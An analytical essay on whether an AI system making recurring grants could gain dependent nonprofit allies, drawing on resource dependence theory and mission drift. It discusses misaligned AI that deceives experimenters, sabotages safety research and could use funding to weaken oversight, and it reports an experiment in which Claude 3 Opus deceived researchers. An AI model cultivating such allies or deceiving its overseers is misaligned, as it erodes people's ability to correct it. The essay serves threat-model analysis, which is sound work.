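# How dependence on grants could turn organizations into allies of an AI funder

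## The question, and how an AI system could become a funder

Charities, museums, research institutes, advocacy groups and other nonprofit organizations pay for much of their work with grants. A grant is money that a foundation, government agency, company or wealthy person gives for some purpose without expecting repayment, and the organization that receives it is the grantee. Many grants are recurring, which means they continue only if the funder agrees to renew them every year or every few years. Scholars of nonprofits have long argued over whether this arrangement leads grantees to favor their funders, even when the funders ask for nothing.

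An AI system could become a funder, meaning that its own choices determine who receives grants, regardless of who legally holds the money. The question is whether an AI funder that makes recurring grants could acquire a set of independent organizations that serve its interests without ever telling them to. A system's interests here are the outcomes its choices tend to favor, whether or not it feels anything. The question matters most for a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, because organizations friendly to it might hinder people trying to correct it.

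### How grants keep a nonprofit running

A restricted grant pays for one named project, and the grantee may not spend the money on anything else. An unrestricted grant goes to the organization as a whole, which can spend it on rent, salaries or a new idea. The Gates Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Accelerate Charitable Giving* is a programme of project grants with typical conditions. The money covers one year, and grantees must report in English and be ready to attend up to three meetings with the other grantees. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, an average of a little over $300,000 each.

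Short-term project grants are common. In a white paper on philanthropy, Google complains that one-year grant cycles push nonprofits toward quick fixes, and that caps on overhead (the share of a grant that may go to general running costs) keep them from paying engineers. Google has a commercial interest in making this complaint, since it sells the kind of technology it wants nonprofits to buy, but the practices it describes are real.

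These habits explain why the loss of one grant can close a programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes one nonprofit, Curious Learning, that raises about $2 million a year, 75 percent of it from institutional funders. Suppose five funders gave equal shares of that $1.5 million. Losing one would cut the organization's budget by $300,000, or 15 percent. But if that grant paid all of one programme's staff, the programme could close, because restrictions on the other four grants might prevent the organization from using them to fill the gap. Finding a new funder also takes time and money. Galyean, who leads the team at Curious Learning, estimates that nonprofits generally spend $5,000 to $10,000 worth of staff effort on each application, with no guarantee of success.

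In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the US agency that funds history, literature and similar subjects (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). One museum lost $350,000 for a new heating, ventilation and air conditioning system, a project that can't be done for half the money (Fortune, 2026). Cancelling a grant midway is harsher than declining to renew it, but both leave a similar gap in the budget.

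An organization's dependence on a funder is how badly it needs the funder's money and how hard it would be to get the same money elsewhere.

### Why anyone would let an AI system direct money

Part of the reason is that there is too much to read. Galyean says AI has cut his cost of applying by perhaps half, and his team now submits twice as many applications a year. He expects that if everyone does this, foundations will be overwhelmed with applications. The natural response is for foundations to use AI too. One foundation with four staff told the nonprofit data service Candid that it may do so if AI can increase its capacity.

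There will also be more money to give away. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations. Organizations that suddenly had to give away billions of dollars well, and whose founders made that money from AI, would be tempted to let an AI system choose the grants.

Software can already make recurring donations. Lake (2026), in *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity*, reports that Trussell, which supports food banks, received a monthly direct debit that an AI agent made from start to finish. The payments company GoCardless set it up within a testing scheme of the UK's financial regulator. A person can choose the charity and leave the rest to such an agent, but letting the agent choose too would be a small further step, and many busy donors would probably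 take it.

### Paying AI systems that may be misaligned

A stranger reason comes from AI safety research, where several researchers propose paying AI systems, including misaligned ones, and letting them decide how to use the money.

The argument for paying AI systems starts with a misaligned system that is capable but not very powerful. Its developers will retrain it or shut it down if it pursues its goals openly, and it gets nothing it values if it works honestly. So it may as well try sabotage or escape, even at poor odds. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Payment is meant to give the system a cooperative option.

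Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a deal between a developer and an AI system that secretly works against it but has little chance, roughly one percent or less, of ever gaining significant control of the future. Such a system should also expect a more capable successor to replace it soon. The system agrees, among other things, to stop sabotaging safety research, show how it is misaligned, and report security holes it knows about. In return, the developer donates money to a foundation, earmarked for furthering the system's interests. The foundation is needed because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract. Its trustees would represent the system, and together they would decide what to do with the money. They could, for example, buy computing power so the system can reflect on its values, invest the money for later, or donate it to the system's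 favorite cause.

Most of the money would probably sit in escrow for years, until people have better tools for checking whether the system did what it agreed to do. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes the general form of such deals, in which people pay later if they can verify that the system complied and would spend the resources acceptably.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, adds that payment would be cheaper if developers trained systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system takes $40 for certain over a coin flip between $100 and nothing, although the flip is worth $50 on average. It also prefers a modest, reliable income to a gamble on taking over the world, at least when it considers payment more likely than a successful takeover. The paper also proposes paying systems to reveal their misalignment. A system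 with enough money and the freedom to spend it, subject to vetting, would buy what it ultimately values, and people could see what that is.

So letting the system choose how to spend its money is central to the plan. If it can't direct a payment, it has little reason to cooperate, and people learn little about its goals. Of the things it might choose, giving to a charity is about the easiest for people to carry out and the least alarming.

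An AI system has already become a funder on a small scale. Transformer recounts how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would stop deceiving experimenters if it could object to tasks it disliked. Some versions of the offer added money for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to take its complaint to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The researchers still paid out the promised $4,000. According to Fish, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Strange, Strange World of Alignment Training* (2025), $2,000 went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety research center that Claude had named as its preferred organization, and $1,500 went to a fund for animal charities. Most of Claude's requests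 had concerned efforts to give AI systems good values, but Fish decided the final split himself.

Nobody knows whether deals like this will work on systems that are actually misaligned. A system may not believe the offer, because researchers often deceive models in tests. It is also unclear whether an agreement with one running copy of a model binds the others, or whether models want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the last question does not matter much as long as the systems act as if they can make deals.

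*Risk-Averse AIs* considers whether the payments could be dangerous. A system might spend its money on a rebellion, or save it up and gradually take control of civilization. The paper argues that the sums can be small, that people would likely shut down any system caught spending suspiciously, and that these systems will hold positions of power with or without pay. It compares the payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds little to their ability to stage a coup and may reduce their wish to. This is a decent answer to the worry about suspicious purchases, but less clearly an answer to the worry about grants, because each grant could be innocent while the grants together gradually change the recipients.

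### Three degrees of control over grants

AI systems can have a small or large role in deciding who gets grants. Much of the talk about "AI in grantmaking" concerns the mildest form, in which a system screens applications and people make the awards. *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?* (Mika, 2025) reports that even this was rare in Candid's most recent survey, where 1 percent of 529 US foundations used generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Another 3 percent expected to within a few years, 19 percent said maybe and 12 percent did not know. Foundations seem to regard choosing grantees as different from other uses of AI, rather than being reluctant about AI in general, since the Center for Effective Philanthropy found that almost two-thirds of foundations and nonprofits use it somewhere in their work.

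Foundations that use screening tools tend to limit the tools' influence over decisions. The GitLab Foundation vets applicants with a tool called Grant Guardian, and one of its staff told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a bad result leads to questions rather than a rejection. Wagh and Hanna's *The Future of Grant-Making* describes a trial at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social entrepreneurs, of a screening system built on GPT-4, now a very old model. The system was most reliable on objective matters, such as whether an application was complete or fell within the right region. Experienced reviewers used it selectively. Inexperienced reviewers became more consistent with its help, as one would expect if they relied on it more. A foundation that replaces experienced staff with cheaper, less experienced ones would presumably see more of that reliance.

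An AI system that screens grants can also end up deciding on them without anyone announcing it. In the humanities purge, officials fed grant descriptions to ChatGPT and asked whether each one concerned diversity, equity and inclusion. The ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies that sued over the cuts, says the resulting list replaced the one drawn up by the agency's own staff. The government then argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as Collins reports. The ruling settles who is legally responsible. The officials plainly set the aim, but it is still an open question whether they or ChatGPT in practice picked many of the grants to cut.

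A system has more control when it directs a budget that people hold. They own the account and can veto a payment, but by default the money goes where the system chooses. Claude's $4,000 came close to this, with Fish holding the money. A clearer example would be a donor who tells an agent to give away $500 a month as it thinks best. The system's control depends on how often people use their veto. If they never use it, because each proposed grant looks fine, the system remains in charge.

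An AI system would have the most control if it ran a legal entity, such as a foundation or a company, though present law gives it no way to own one outright. Salib thinks the law should let AI systems hold property and make contracts, as it already lets corporations do. The foundation that Redwood Research proposes would give a system some of this control without new rights, because its trustees would have a duty to represent the system. There is some pressure to go further. *Risk-Averse AIs* ranks the ways of making an offer credible, from personal promises through company policies and charitable trusts to full economic rights, and predicts that each step will earn more of the system's trust. But an arrangement that better protects the system from people who might break their word also leaves those people less able to intervene if they come to dislike its grants.

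An AI system that directs a budget or runs an entity is an AI funder. One that screens applications becomes an AI funder only if the people overseeing it stop judging for themselves.

### What an allied organization is

An allied organization is an independent organization that can be expected to act in a funder's interest when it matters, without being ordered to. Other kinds of supporters can look the same from outside. In a hypothetical case, a legislature is considering a law that would force developers to withdraw any AI model that fails an outside audit. An AI funder would be better off if the law failed, and a policy institute that depends on the funder's grants testifies against the law.

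The institute might be a front group, which a sponsor sets up or directs while hiding its own role. An investigator could then find the sponsor's instructions. It might instead be a contractor, paid to testify under an explicit agreement, whose service ends when the payments do. Or it might simply agree with the funder. In that case, its staff opposed such laws before the first grant, would oppose them without it, and would testify for the other side if their analysis supported it.

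An ally has its own board and mission and takes no instructions from the funder, and its staff may sincerely believe every word of their testimony. It is more dependable than a group that merely happens to agree with the funder on some questions, because it can be expected to take the funder's side on new questions too, even ones nobody had thought of when the grants began. The grants may have made it dependable, or the funder may have tried many organizations and kept the dependable ones. In practice the line between agreement and alliance is blurry, and one piece of testimony will not show whether an organization is an ally.

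### The argument in five premises

The argument that an AI funder could acquire allies in this way runs as follows.

1. An AI system comes to decide recurring grants.
2. Some grantees come to depend on those grants.
3. Dependent grantees change to suit the funder, or the funder keeps the congenial ones and drops the rest.
4. The result serves the system's interests, though the system never states them.
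5. This weakens human oversight of AI, and people find it hard to notice.

Evidence about human funders bears mostly on the two middle premises, that grantees come to depend on recurring grants and that they then change to suit the funder or survive because they suit it. Researchers have studied both for decades with foundations, governments and companies as the funders. Applying their findings to an AI funder is an inference, but a plausible one, since the grantees would still be people with salaries to pay. The closest existing case is giving by AI companies, where people still choose the recipients. Varela, in *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence*, asks whether the free services and staff that these companies offer nonprofits are too good to be true.

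The premise that an AI system will decide recurring grants is a forecast. The evidence for it so far is thin: one monthly direct debit, one $4,000 experiment, some proposals, and a survey in which most foundations said no. But people could make it true fairly quickly, just by deciding to.

It is conjecture that the result would serve the AI system's interests, and the conjecture has two versions. In the strategic version, a misaligned system with hidden goals works out that friendly organizations would be useful and gives accordingly. This requires foresight, patience and a good model of how institutions behave. The unplanned version requires much less. A system with a slight, unexamined preference for grantees that speak well of systems like itself could get a similar result without aiming at it, by renewing some grants and dropping others year after year. A search for hidden goals would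 not catch the unplanned version, because it involves no plan.

The last premise is the most speculative, and it depends heavily on who the grantees are. Funding only food banks would probably do little to weaken oversight of AI. The money would have to reach organizations that can affect that oversight, such as groups that audit AI systems, advise legislators, write technical standards or report on the industry. Half of Claude's $4,000 went to a center that studies how to make AI systems safe. Most people who worry about AI would have applauded that gift, but a misaligned system might make the same kind of grants at first.

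## What it means to depend on a funder

Receiving a grant does not by itself make an organization dependent. A university would hardly notice if a local bank stopped paying $10,000 a year for a lecture series, but a village clinic might close if it lost the same sum. An AI funder would gain little power over organizations like the university, so we need a way to tell dependent organizations from the rest. The usual starting point is the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory of power.

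### Emerson's definition of dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of the relation between two parties, not a trait of a person or group, and traced it to what each party needs from the other. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so "X has power" means little unless we know over whom.

Emerson defines A's dependence on B as rising with A's "motivational investment", meaning how badly A wants what B can grant or withhold, and falling with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Jaquette's lecture for education students, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, gives the example of a professor who wants research money from a foundation. The professor is very dependent if the research cannot go on without the money and nobody else would pay for it, but less so if the research could manage without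 a grant or if several other organizations would fund it.

Emerson left the exact formula for researchers to find out, but he insisted that the burdens of using the alternatives count. If another funder would pay the professor the same amount, but only after a year of applications and a new accounting system, that funder is a partial alternative.

Let A be a funder and B its grantee. Emerson writes Pab for the power of A over B, and Dba for the dependence of B on A. His theory then comes down to a pair of equations:

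Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

A funder's power over a grantee is how much resistance from the grantee the funder could overcome. It equals the grantee's dependence on the funder. Likewise, the grantee's power over the funder equals the funder's dependence on the grantee. The funder's power advantage is its power over the grantee minus the grantee's power over it, which is negative if the grantee has more power.

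Two parties can also depend heavily on each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body, which made the bodies for its cars. General Motors could not easily get as many bodies elsewhere, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors. Each had a great deal of power over the other, though neither may have had much of an advantage. Emerson calls the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relation.

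If the only evidence that a grantee depends on its funder is that it does what the funder wants, the equations are true by definition and predict nothing. Dependence has to be measured separately from compliance. Emerson reports two experiments on groups that came close to doing this. People conformed more when they were more invested in the group, and less when other groups would accept them.

### Power that nobody uses

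Power in Emerson's sense is a potential, which shows only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. A funder that has never asked its grantees for anything may still have a lot of power over them, and this could go unseen for years. So a long and friendly history is weak evidence that a grantee is free, because the funder may never have wanted anything the grantee minded giving.

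The funder's power also extends beyond the purpose of the grant. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. Similarly, a foundation that pays for a charity's after-school classes could have some power over the charity's position on a bill unrelated to schools.

Power can also shift without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves nearby and befriends the first but not the second. The first child now needs the second less, while the second needs the first as much as before. Emerson predicts that the first child will slowly come to dominate, even if none of the three understands what is happening. The second child agrees more often, the first notices, and this becomes the usual pattern between them.

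Suppose a foundation that used to get ten good applications a year starts getting fifty. It can now replace any of its grantees more easily, so its power over all of them has grown, even though it treats them exactly as before. If they notice the competition, they will probably become more careful about disagreeing with the foundation.

Emerson's story is a thought experiment, and it does not quite cover a funder that never tells grantees what it wants, because the dominant child in the story proposes games. A funder that proposes nothing could still get its way, but its grantees would have to guess what it would like.

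Some powerful parties also hold back. Crook, Craighead and Autry (2017), in *Hold Back or Held Back*, ask why firms with power over a buyer or supplier sometimes should not, or cannot, use it. Close ties between the two sides may be part of the reason. Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe Provan and Gassenheimer's study of American furniture dealers, in which powerful suppliers were much less likely to press dealers over profit margins, sales quotas and new product lines when the two had close working ties. Foundations often have similar ties with grantees they have supported for years. But the stronger party chooses this restraint, and a funder that changed its mind could still use its power.

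### What Pfeffer and Salancik added

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built Emerson's idea into a theory of organizations, now known as resource dependence theory. Its central claim is that those who control resources an organization needs gain influence over what it does. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), they argue that an organization's dependence on an outsider varies with how important the resource is, how much discretion the outsider has over it, and how concentrated control of it is.

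Importance has two parts, size and criticality. Size is the exchange's share of an organization's total inputs or outputs. Jaquette points out that carmakers and computer makers both buy steel, but steel is a much larger share of what carmakers buy. Criticality is whether the organization could keep working if the resource disappeared. Electricity is a small part of most offices' costs, yet few offices could function for a day without it.

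The electricity company also shows why discretion matters. Every organization needs electricity, but, as Jaquette notes, the company can't simply refuse to sell it, so that need gives the company little power over how its customers behave.

Discretion also distinguishes recurring grants from other gifts. A donor who gives an endowment with no strings attached keeps very little control, however much the recipient needed the money. A funder that renews a grant annually can decide each year whether to continue it. This discretion doesn't require ownership. A foundation officer who decides on renewals has it, and so would an AI funder.

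Concentration depends on how few other funders control the same resource and whether the organization could turn to them. Counting funders can be misleading, because ten foundations that all follow the same adviser's recommendations are closer to one source than to ten.

Dependence need not trouble an organization while its funding is plentiful and secure. The organization is vulnerable because that could change. A grantee whose grant has been renewed routinely for twenty years may be highly dependent and not think about it until the foundation appoints a new director.

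Dependence does not guarantee obedience, and Pfeffer and Salancik list ten conditions under which an organization will comply with an outside demand. Put in terms of a grantee and its funder, they are:

1. The grantee is aware of the demand.
2. It gets some resources from the funder.
3. Those resources are a critical or important part of its operation.
4. The funder controls who gets or uses them, and the grantee has no other source.
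5. The grantee controls nothing that is critical to the funder's own operation and survival.
6. The funder can see what the grantee does and judge whether it has complied.
7. Complying does not conflict with the demands of others on whom the grantee relies.
8. The grantee does not control what the funder demands or how the funder expresses it.
9. The grantee is able to do what the funder wants.
10. The grantee wants to survive.

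Few grantees would fully meet all ten conditions, so the list is more useful as a guide to what makes compliance likely than as a strict test. Several concern what each side knows, which Emerson mostly left out. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that organizations do not always recognize a demand, and that the party making it may have trouble judging whether they have met it. Organizations can exploit this by withholding information or creating the illusion that they have already complied. A grantee that writes the only report on its own work has an obvious chance to do so.

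The condition that the grantee must know of the demand is hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI funder could gain allies without telling them anything. The claim could still hold if grantees can guess what the funder wants, or if the funder keeps funding only the grantees that already suit it.

Conflicting demands are another reason a dependent grantee may not comply. Organizations rely on several others with different interests, and the conflicts between them arise issue by issue. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) describes this as arguably the most distinctive insight in resource dependence theory and says scholars have widely neglected it. For example, a charity cannot fully satisfy both its biggest funder and its members if they want opposite things.

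If that is right, a funder should have the most influence on questions that a grantee's other supporters do not care about. People who give to a food bank care whether it feeds people, and few would notice or mind what it told a legislature about audits of AI models. An AI funder whose interests other donors do not share might therefore face little competing pressure on a grantee's positions.

### A worked example

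A nonprofit with a budget of $2.0 million a year might get $800,000 from one large funder, $300,000 from each of two smaller funders, and $600,000 from members. A common way to measure how concentrated such an income is, borrowed from the study of markets, is to square each source's share and add the results.

| Source | Amount | Share of budget | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large funder | $800,000 | 40% | 0.1600 |
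| Second funder | $300,000 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| Third funder | $300,000 | 15% | 0.0225 |
| Members | $600,000 | 30% | 0.0900 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | 100% | 0.2950 |

A nonprofit with a single source of income would score 1, and one with four equal sources would score 0.25. This one scores 0.295, so its income is about as concentrated as if it had between three and four equal sources. The calculation treats the members as one source, which is right only if they would all leave together. If 600 members pay $1,000 each and decide independently whether to leave, their part of the score falls to almost zero and the total to about 0.205.

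The score's bigger weakness is that it covers only the size of each grant, while Emerson's definition also includes what the nonprofit could get elsewhere. Suppose the nonprofit could replace half of the large grant within a year. If that funder left, it would lose the other $400,000, or 20 percent of its budget. That is about four jobs if the nonprofit has twenty employees and spends nearly all its money on them. Now suppose nothing could replace the second funder's $300,000, perhaps because no one else pays for that kind of work. If that funder left, the nonprofit would lose 15 percent of its budget, or about three jobs. The large grant adds seven times as much to the concentration score as the second funder's grant does, but the loss would be only a third larger.

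How long it takes to find new money also matters. When the large funder leaves, the nonprofit is short the full $800,000 a year until a replacement arrives. It could wait if it had a year's savings, but with only a month's it would have to start laying people off immediately, and its director would have good reason to treat the whole grant as at risk.

The funder depends much less on the nonprofit. If it gives away $50 million a year, $800,000 is 1.6 percent of its giving, so it would lose at most 1.6 percent of what it pays for, even if no other organization could do the same work. If we use these percentages as crude measures of dependence, the nonprofit's is 20 and the funder's is at most 1.6, which gives the funder a power advantage of at least 18.4 points. The true gap is probably wider, because if the relationship ends, the nonprofit has to dismiss staff while the funder still has its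 $800,000.

A grant that pays for one team can also affect the rest of the organization. Pfeffer and Salancik expect people who bring in important resources to gain influence inside their organization. Jaquette, who once taught at the University of Arizona, recalls that federal research money was the university's biggest source of revenue and prestige, and that this gave science and engineering faculty more influence than other faculty. A research team that brought in 40 percent of a nonprofit's budget would presumably be hard to overrule too, and it would have the most to lose from annoying the funder.

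### Small grants, good names and free computing

Calculations like these work best for large cash grants that matter roughly in proportion to their size. Suppose the nonprofit also receives a $40,000 annual grant for an outside audit. The grant is about 2 percent of its budget and adds almost nothing to the concentration score. But if the other three funders require audited accounts, losing the audit could put $1.4 million at risk, which makes the small grant clearly critical by Pfeffer and Salancik's test.

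It probably still gives the funder little power. The nonprofit could save $40,000 by leaving a post empty for a few months, or ask one of the other funders, who want the audit anyway. In general, an organization depends on a small amount of cash only until it can find the same amount elsewhere. A small contribution gives its provider lasting power when money cannot easily buy a substitute, as with access to a confidential dataset or the time of one of the few people who understand it.

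A funder may also need its grantee's good reputation. A company with a poor reputation might gain far more from supporting a respected children's hospital than you would expect from the size of the gift. The funder's dependence in the worked example would then be well above 1.6. There is some evidence that nonprofits can gain power over funders in roughly this way. Nienhüser describes a 1980 study by Provan, Beyer and Kruytbosch of nonprofits and the umbrella organization that financed them. Nonprofits were more independent of the umbrella organization, and had more power in dealing with it, if they had more ties to the local elite and to other member organizations and if the community wanted their services more.

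Pfeffer and Salancik were more cautious about reputation. Wry and colleagues note that the pair thought legitimacy matters mainly when whoever confers it also controls valuable information or material resources. The two views are compatible if ties to the local elite helped the umbrella organization raise money, which seems likely. A grantee that could offer a funder only its reputation would be in a weaker position, and weaker still if many other charities could offer the same.

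Even when a funder relies on a grantee for its good name, the grantee still needs the funder's money. A museum that has named a wing after a donor may want the next gift as much as the donor wants the name to stay on the wall. Both then have a strong reason to avoid a quarrel, so a grantee with bargaining power may still say very little against its funder.

Free software and computing may not appear in a cash budget, but Emerson's rule that the costs of alternatives count helps to estimate how much a nonprofit depends on them. Suppose a company gives a nonprofit computing that would otherwise cost $60,000 a year, and that moving to another supplier would take $70,000 worth of an engineer's time. Losing the gift would then cost the nonprofit $130,000 in the first year and $60,000 in each later year. But as staff learn the company's tools, store data in its formats and build new services on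 them, the cost of moving may rise every year. The nonprofit's dependence then grows even if the gift stays the same size.

The form of a gift greatly affects how much a nonprofit depends on the funder. A company that runs a service on its own machines can start charging for it, change it or switch it off. If the company instead lets the nonprofit download the software and keep it for good, it gives up most of that control, and the nonprofit depends on the company only for updates and repairs.

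### How far to trust the theory

Davis and Cobb report that other publications had cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book on resource dependence theory 3,334 times by July 2008. They suggest that the theory may be popular partly because of the mood of the times and Stanford's dominance in training organization scholars, as well as its accuracy. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and judged the vast majority of the citations to be ceremonial. Pfeffer complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a "metaphorical statement about organizations".

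In *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) also called the theory more of an appealing metaphor than a basis for testable research, and they blamed this partly on a confusion between power imbalance and mutual dependence. In the worked example, the nonprofit's dependence is 20 and the funder's is 1.6 on a crude scale. In another pair, the figures might be 60 and 41.6. The imbalance is 18.4 in both cases, but the first funder could leave easily, while a break in the second pair would badly hurt both sides.

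They then tested the distinction on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, and power imbalance made them less likely. As Gulati and Sytch explain the argument, both conditions give a firm a motive to absorb a partner it depends on, but a weaker firm can overcome a stronger partner's resistance only if the partner needs it too. Although nonprofits do not take over foundations, a grantee that wants better terms from its funder is in much the same position as the weaker firm. The paper is better seen as repairing the theory than refuting it, since the revised version's predictions held up. The repair is also partly a return to Emerson, who had already separated power advantage from cohesion.

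Gulati and Sytch studied how two American carmakers dealt with their suppliers. The carmakers did better when they and a supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because the two worked together more and exchanged better information. They did worse when they had the advantage over the supplier. Power over a partner therefore does not always help the stronger party, and a funder that could drop any grantee at will might get less useful work from its grantees than one that needed them.

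Davis and Cobb object mainly to the early evidence. Pfeffer and Salancik tested their ideas about mergers and boards of directors by comparing whole industries, but a pattern among groups may not hold for the members of those groups. Davis and Cobb give the example of the 2008 US presidential election, in which well over 90 percent of African-American voters supported Barack Obama, yet states with a larger share of African-American residents were, if anything, slightly less likely to vote for him. Similarly, Pfeffer and Salancik reported a pattern in how often competitors shared directors, although American law has banned the practice since 1914. Their data probably showed this pattern because the industry categories were so broad that makers of drugs, paint and perfume all counted as competitors. Davis and Cobb add that many of the findings are specific to their era. By the 1990s, companies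 rarely put their main suppliers or bankers on their boards, although the theory had led people to expect that they would.

This is a serious problem for the theory's claims about mergers and boards, but those matter little to a nonprofit and its funder. The evidence on compliance is more relevant, and it comes from individual organizations and their managers. In one of Pfeffer and Salancik's cases, Israeli managers said how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Managers were willing to give up more when a larger share of their firm's sales went to the government. In the other case, American defense contractors that depended more on the government replied more positively to women looking for jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to take affirmative action. Nienhüser also cites a 1991 survey by Saidel of more than 80 nonprofits and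 73 state organizations, in which organizations had more influence when they controlled more important resources.

Nienhüser reviewed dozens of studies like these and judges the theory empirically well confirmed, though researchers can test only its separate propositions, not the whole. That seems fair for the claim that dependence and influence go together. It is less certain that dependence causes the influence, because most of the results are correlations. Perhaps governments give more contracts to firms that already cooperate with them. The Israeli managers were also answering a hypothetical question, so they had nothing at stake.

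These cases have a bigger gap when applied to AI funders, because the Israeli managers and the defense contractors both knew what the government wanted. The managers heard it from a researcher, and the contractors could read it in the law. Their behavior is weak evidence of what dependent organizations do when a funder makes no demand. Nienhüser also points out that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out systematically when an organization will comply with a demand and when it will try to evade it. Their ten conditions are not weighted, so nobody can use them to calculate how a particular grantee will behave.

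Finally, Jaquette doubts that power belongs only to relationships, because this idea leaves out the power, or lack of it, that people carry from one relationship to the next because of their race or sex. Jaquette reports that career advice based on the theory turned out badly whenever it was given to anyone who was not a white man. Something similar may apply to grants. Two nonprofits with identical budgets could have very different chances of replacing a lost funder if other foundations trust one director more readily than the other.

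## What counts as mission drift

Much of the evidence for resource dependence theory concerns single acts of compliance, such as agreeing to invest in one region. A funder would gain more from a grantee that changed its whole direction. Mission drift occurs when what an organization actually pursues moves away from its stated or founding purpose in a way that purpose does not justify. Tremblay-Boire notes in *Change Can Be Good* that writers on nonprofits often use the term but rarely analyze it, because they assume everyone knows what it means. But nearly every organization changes, and people can easily call any change they dislike "drift".

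### Official goals and actual goals

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals, which appear in its charter and annual reports, from its operative goals, which its everyday decisions serve. A hospital's official goal may be to care for a whole town while its managers put most of their new money into a heart unit that attracts wealthy patients. *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions* (Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson, 2014) quotes Perrow's view that official goals are "purposely vague and general". Mission drift is a change in the operative goals, even though the official ones may stay the same.

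A vague official goal makes drift hard to spot, but it can also help an organization resist drift. *Negotiating for survival* (Henderson and Lambert, 2017) describes a Scottish charity that brings performing arts to people in hospitals and hospices. Its manager said that it aims to reach every sick or vulnerable child in Scotland, and that "vulnerable can mean anything". This loose wording let the charity present much the same work to arts, health and education funders, which helped protect that work. A less committed charity could use the same wording to excuse almost any new programme.

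*Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan, 2013) cites the management scholar Mark Moore, who says leaders do this by restating the mission more abstractly until it covers something they already wanted to do. A charity for stray dogs might become a charity for animals, and then one for the natural world, which could run a solar farm. The solar farm would fit the latest mission statement, so the definition of mission drift also refers to the founding purpose.

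### Drift, growth and adaptation

Tremblay-Boire describes two kinds of mission drift. In programmatic drift, a nonprofit takes on programmes that do not fit its mission in order to survive financially. For example, a foundation might encourage a food bank to offer career counselling, since unemployment is why many of its clients need free food. The service is worthwhile, but it may take staff and money away from distributing food. In administrative drift, fundraising and paperwork crowd out the programmes. The food bank still only distributes food, but it distributes less because its staff spend so much time on applications and reports.

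Tremblay-Boire expects programmatic drift to be more common among nonprofits with few funders, and administrative drift among those with many. If so, a charity that looks for more funders to escape the influence of one may end up with more paperwork instead. How much more depends on the funders. The head of another charity in Henderson and Lambert's study said that ten grants of £2,000 took him less effort than one of £20,000, because each small funder wanted only a letter a year.

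Administrative drift resembles what the sociologist Robert Merton called goal displacement, in which people come to care more about an organization's rules than about the aims the rules serve. More generally, goal displacement happens when a means, or the organization's own survival, becomes the end. *Resource Dependence and Effects of Funding Diversification Strategies Among NGOs in Cambodia* (Khieng and Dahles, 2014) describes a nonprofit that ran a restaurant to train disadvantaged young people and help them rejoin the workforce. At one point, though no funder had asked it to, the nonprofit focused so much on the restaurant's income that no trainee moved on for a year.

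In co-optation, by contrast, a powerful outsider draws a critic into its circle, perhaps with a seat on a committee or a share of the money, so that the critic causes less trouble. The critic's mission may drift as a result, but the critic may also use the seat to press the same complaints from inside.

Growth does not change an organization's purpose, so it isn't mission drift. A literacy charity that opens a branch in a second city has only grown, even if it picked the city because a funder lives there.

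Justified adaptation is the hardest to tell from drift. Tremblay-Boire draws on the sociologists Debra Minkoff and Walter Powell, who describe several ways a nonprofit's mission can change. Outside pressure may make it more conservative, which they call accommodation, or the nonprofit's own members may push it to become more militant. It may also broaden while keeping its original intent, which they call reorientation. Under the definition used here, reorientation is not drift, and a conservative or militant turn is drift only if the nonprofit's purpose does not justify it.

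An organization can also fail its purpose by staying the same. Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues (2025), in *Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied a nonprofit whose founders' vision did not match what its members did for beneficiaries. According to *Nonprofits*, a summary of the study by the business school IÉSEG, volunteers eventually steered the organization from technology entrepreneurship to helping people find a place in the labor market. If the aim had always been to help those people, the volunteers changed only the means. The change was drift if the aim was to create technology companies, but drift isn't always harmful, and this change may have been for the better.

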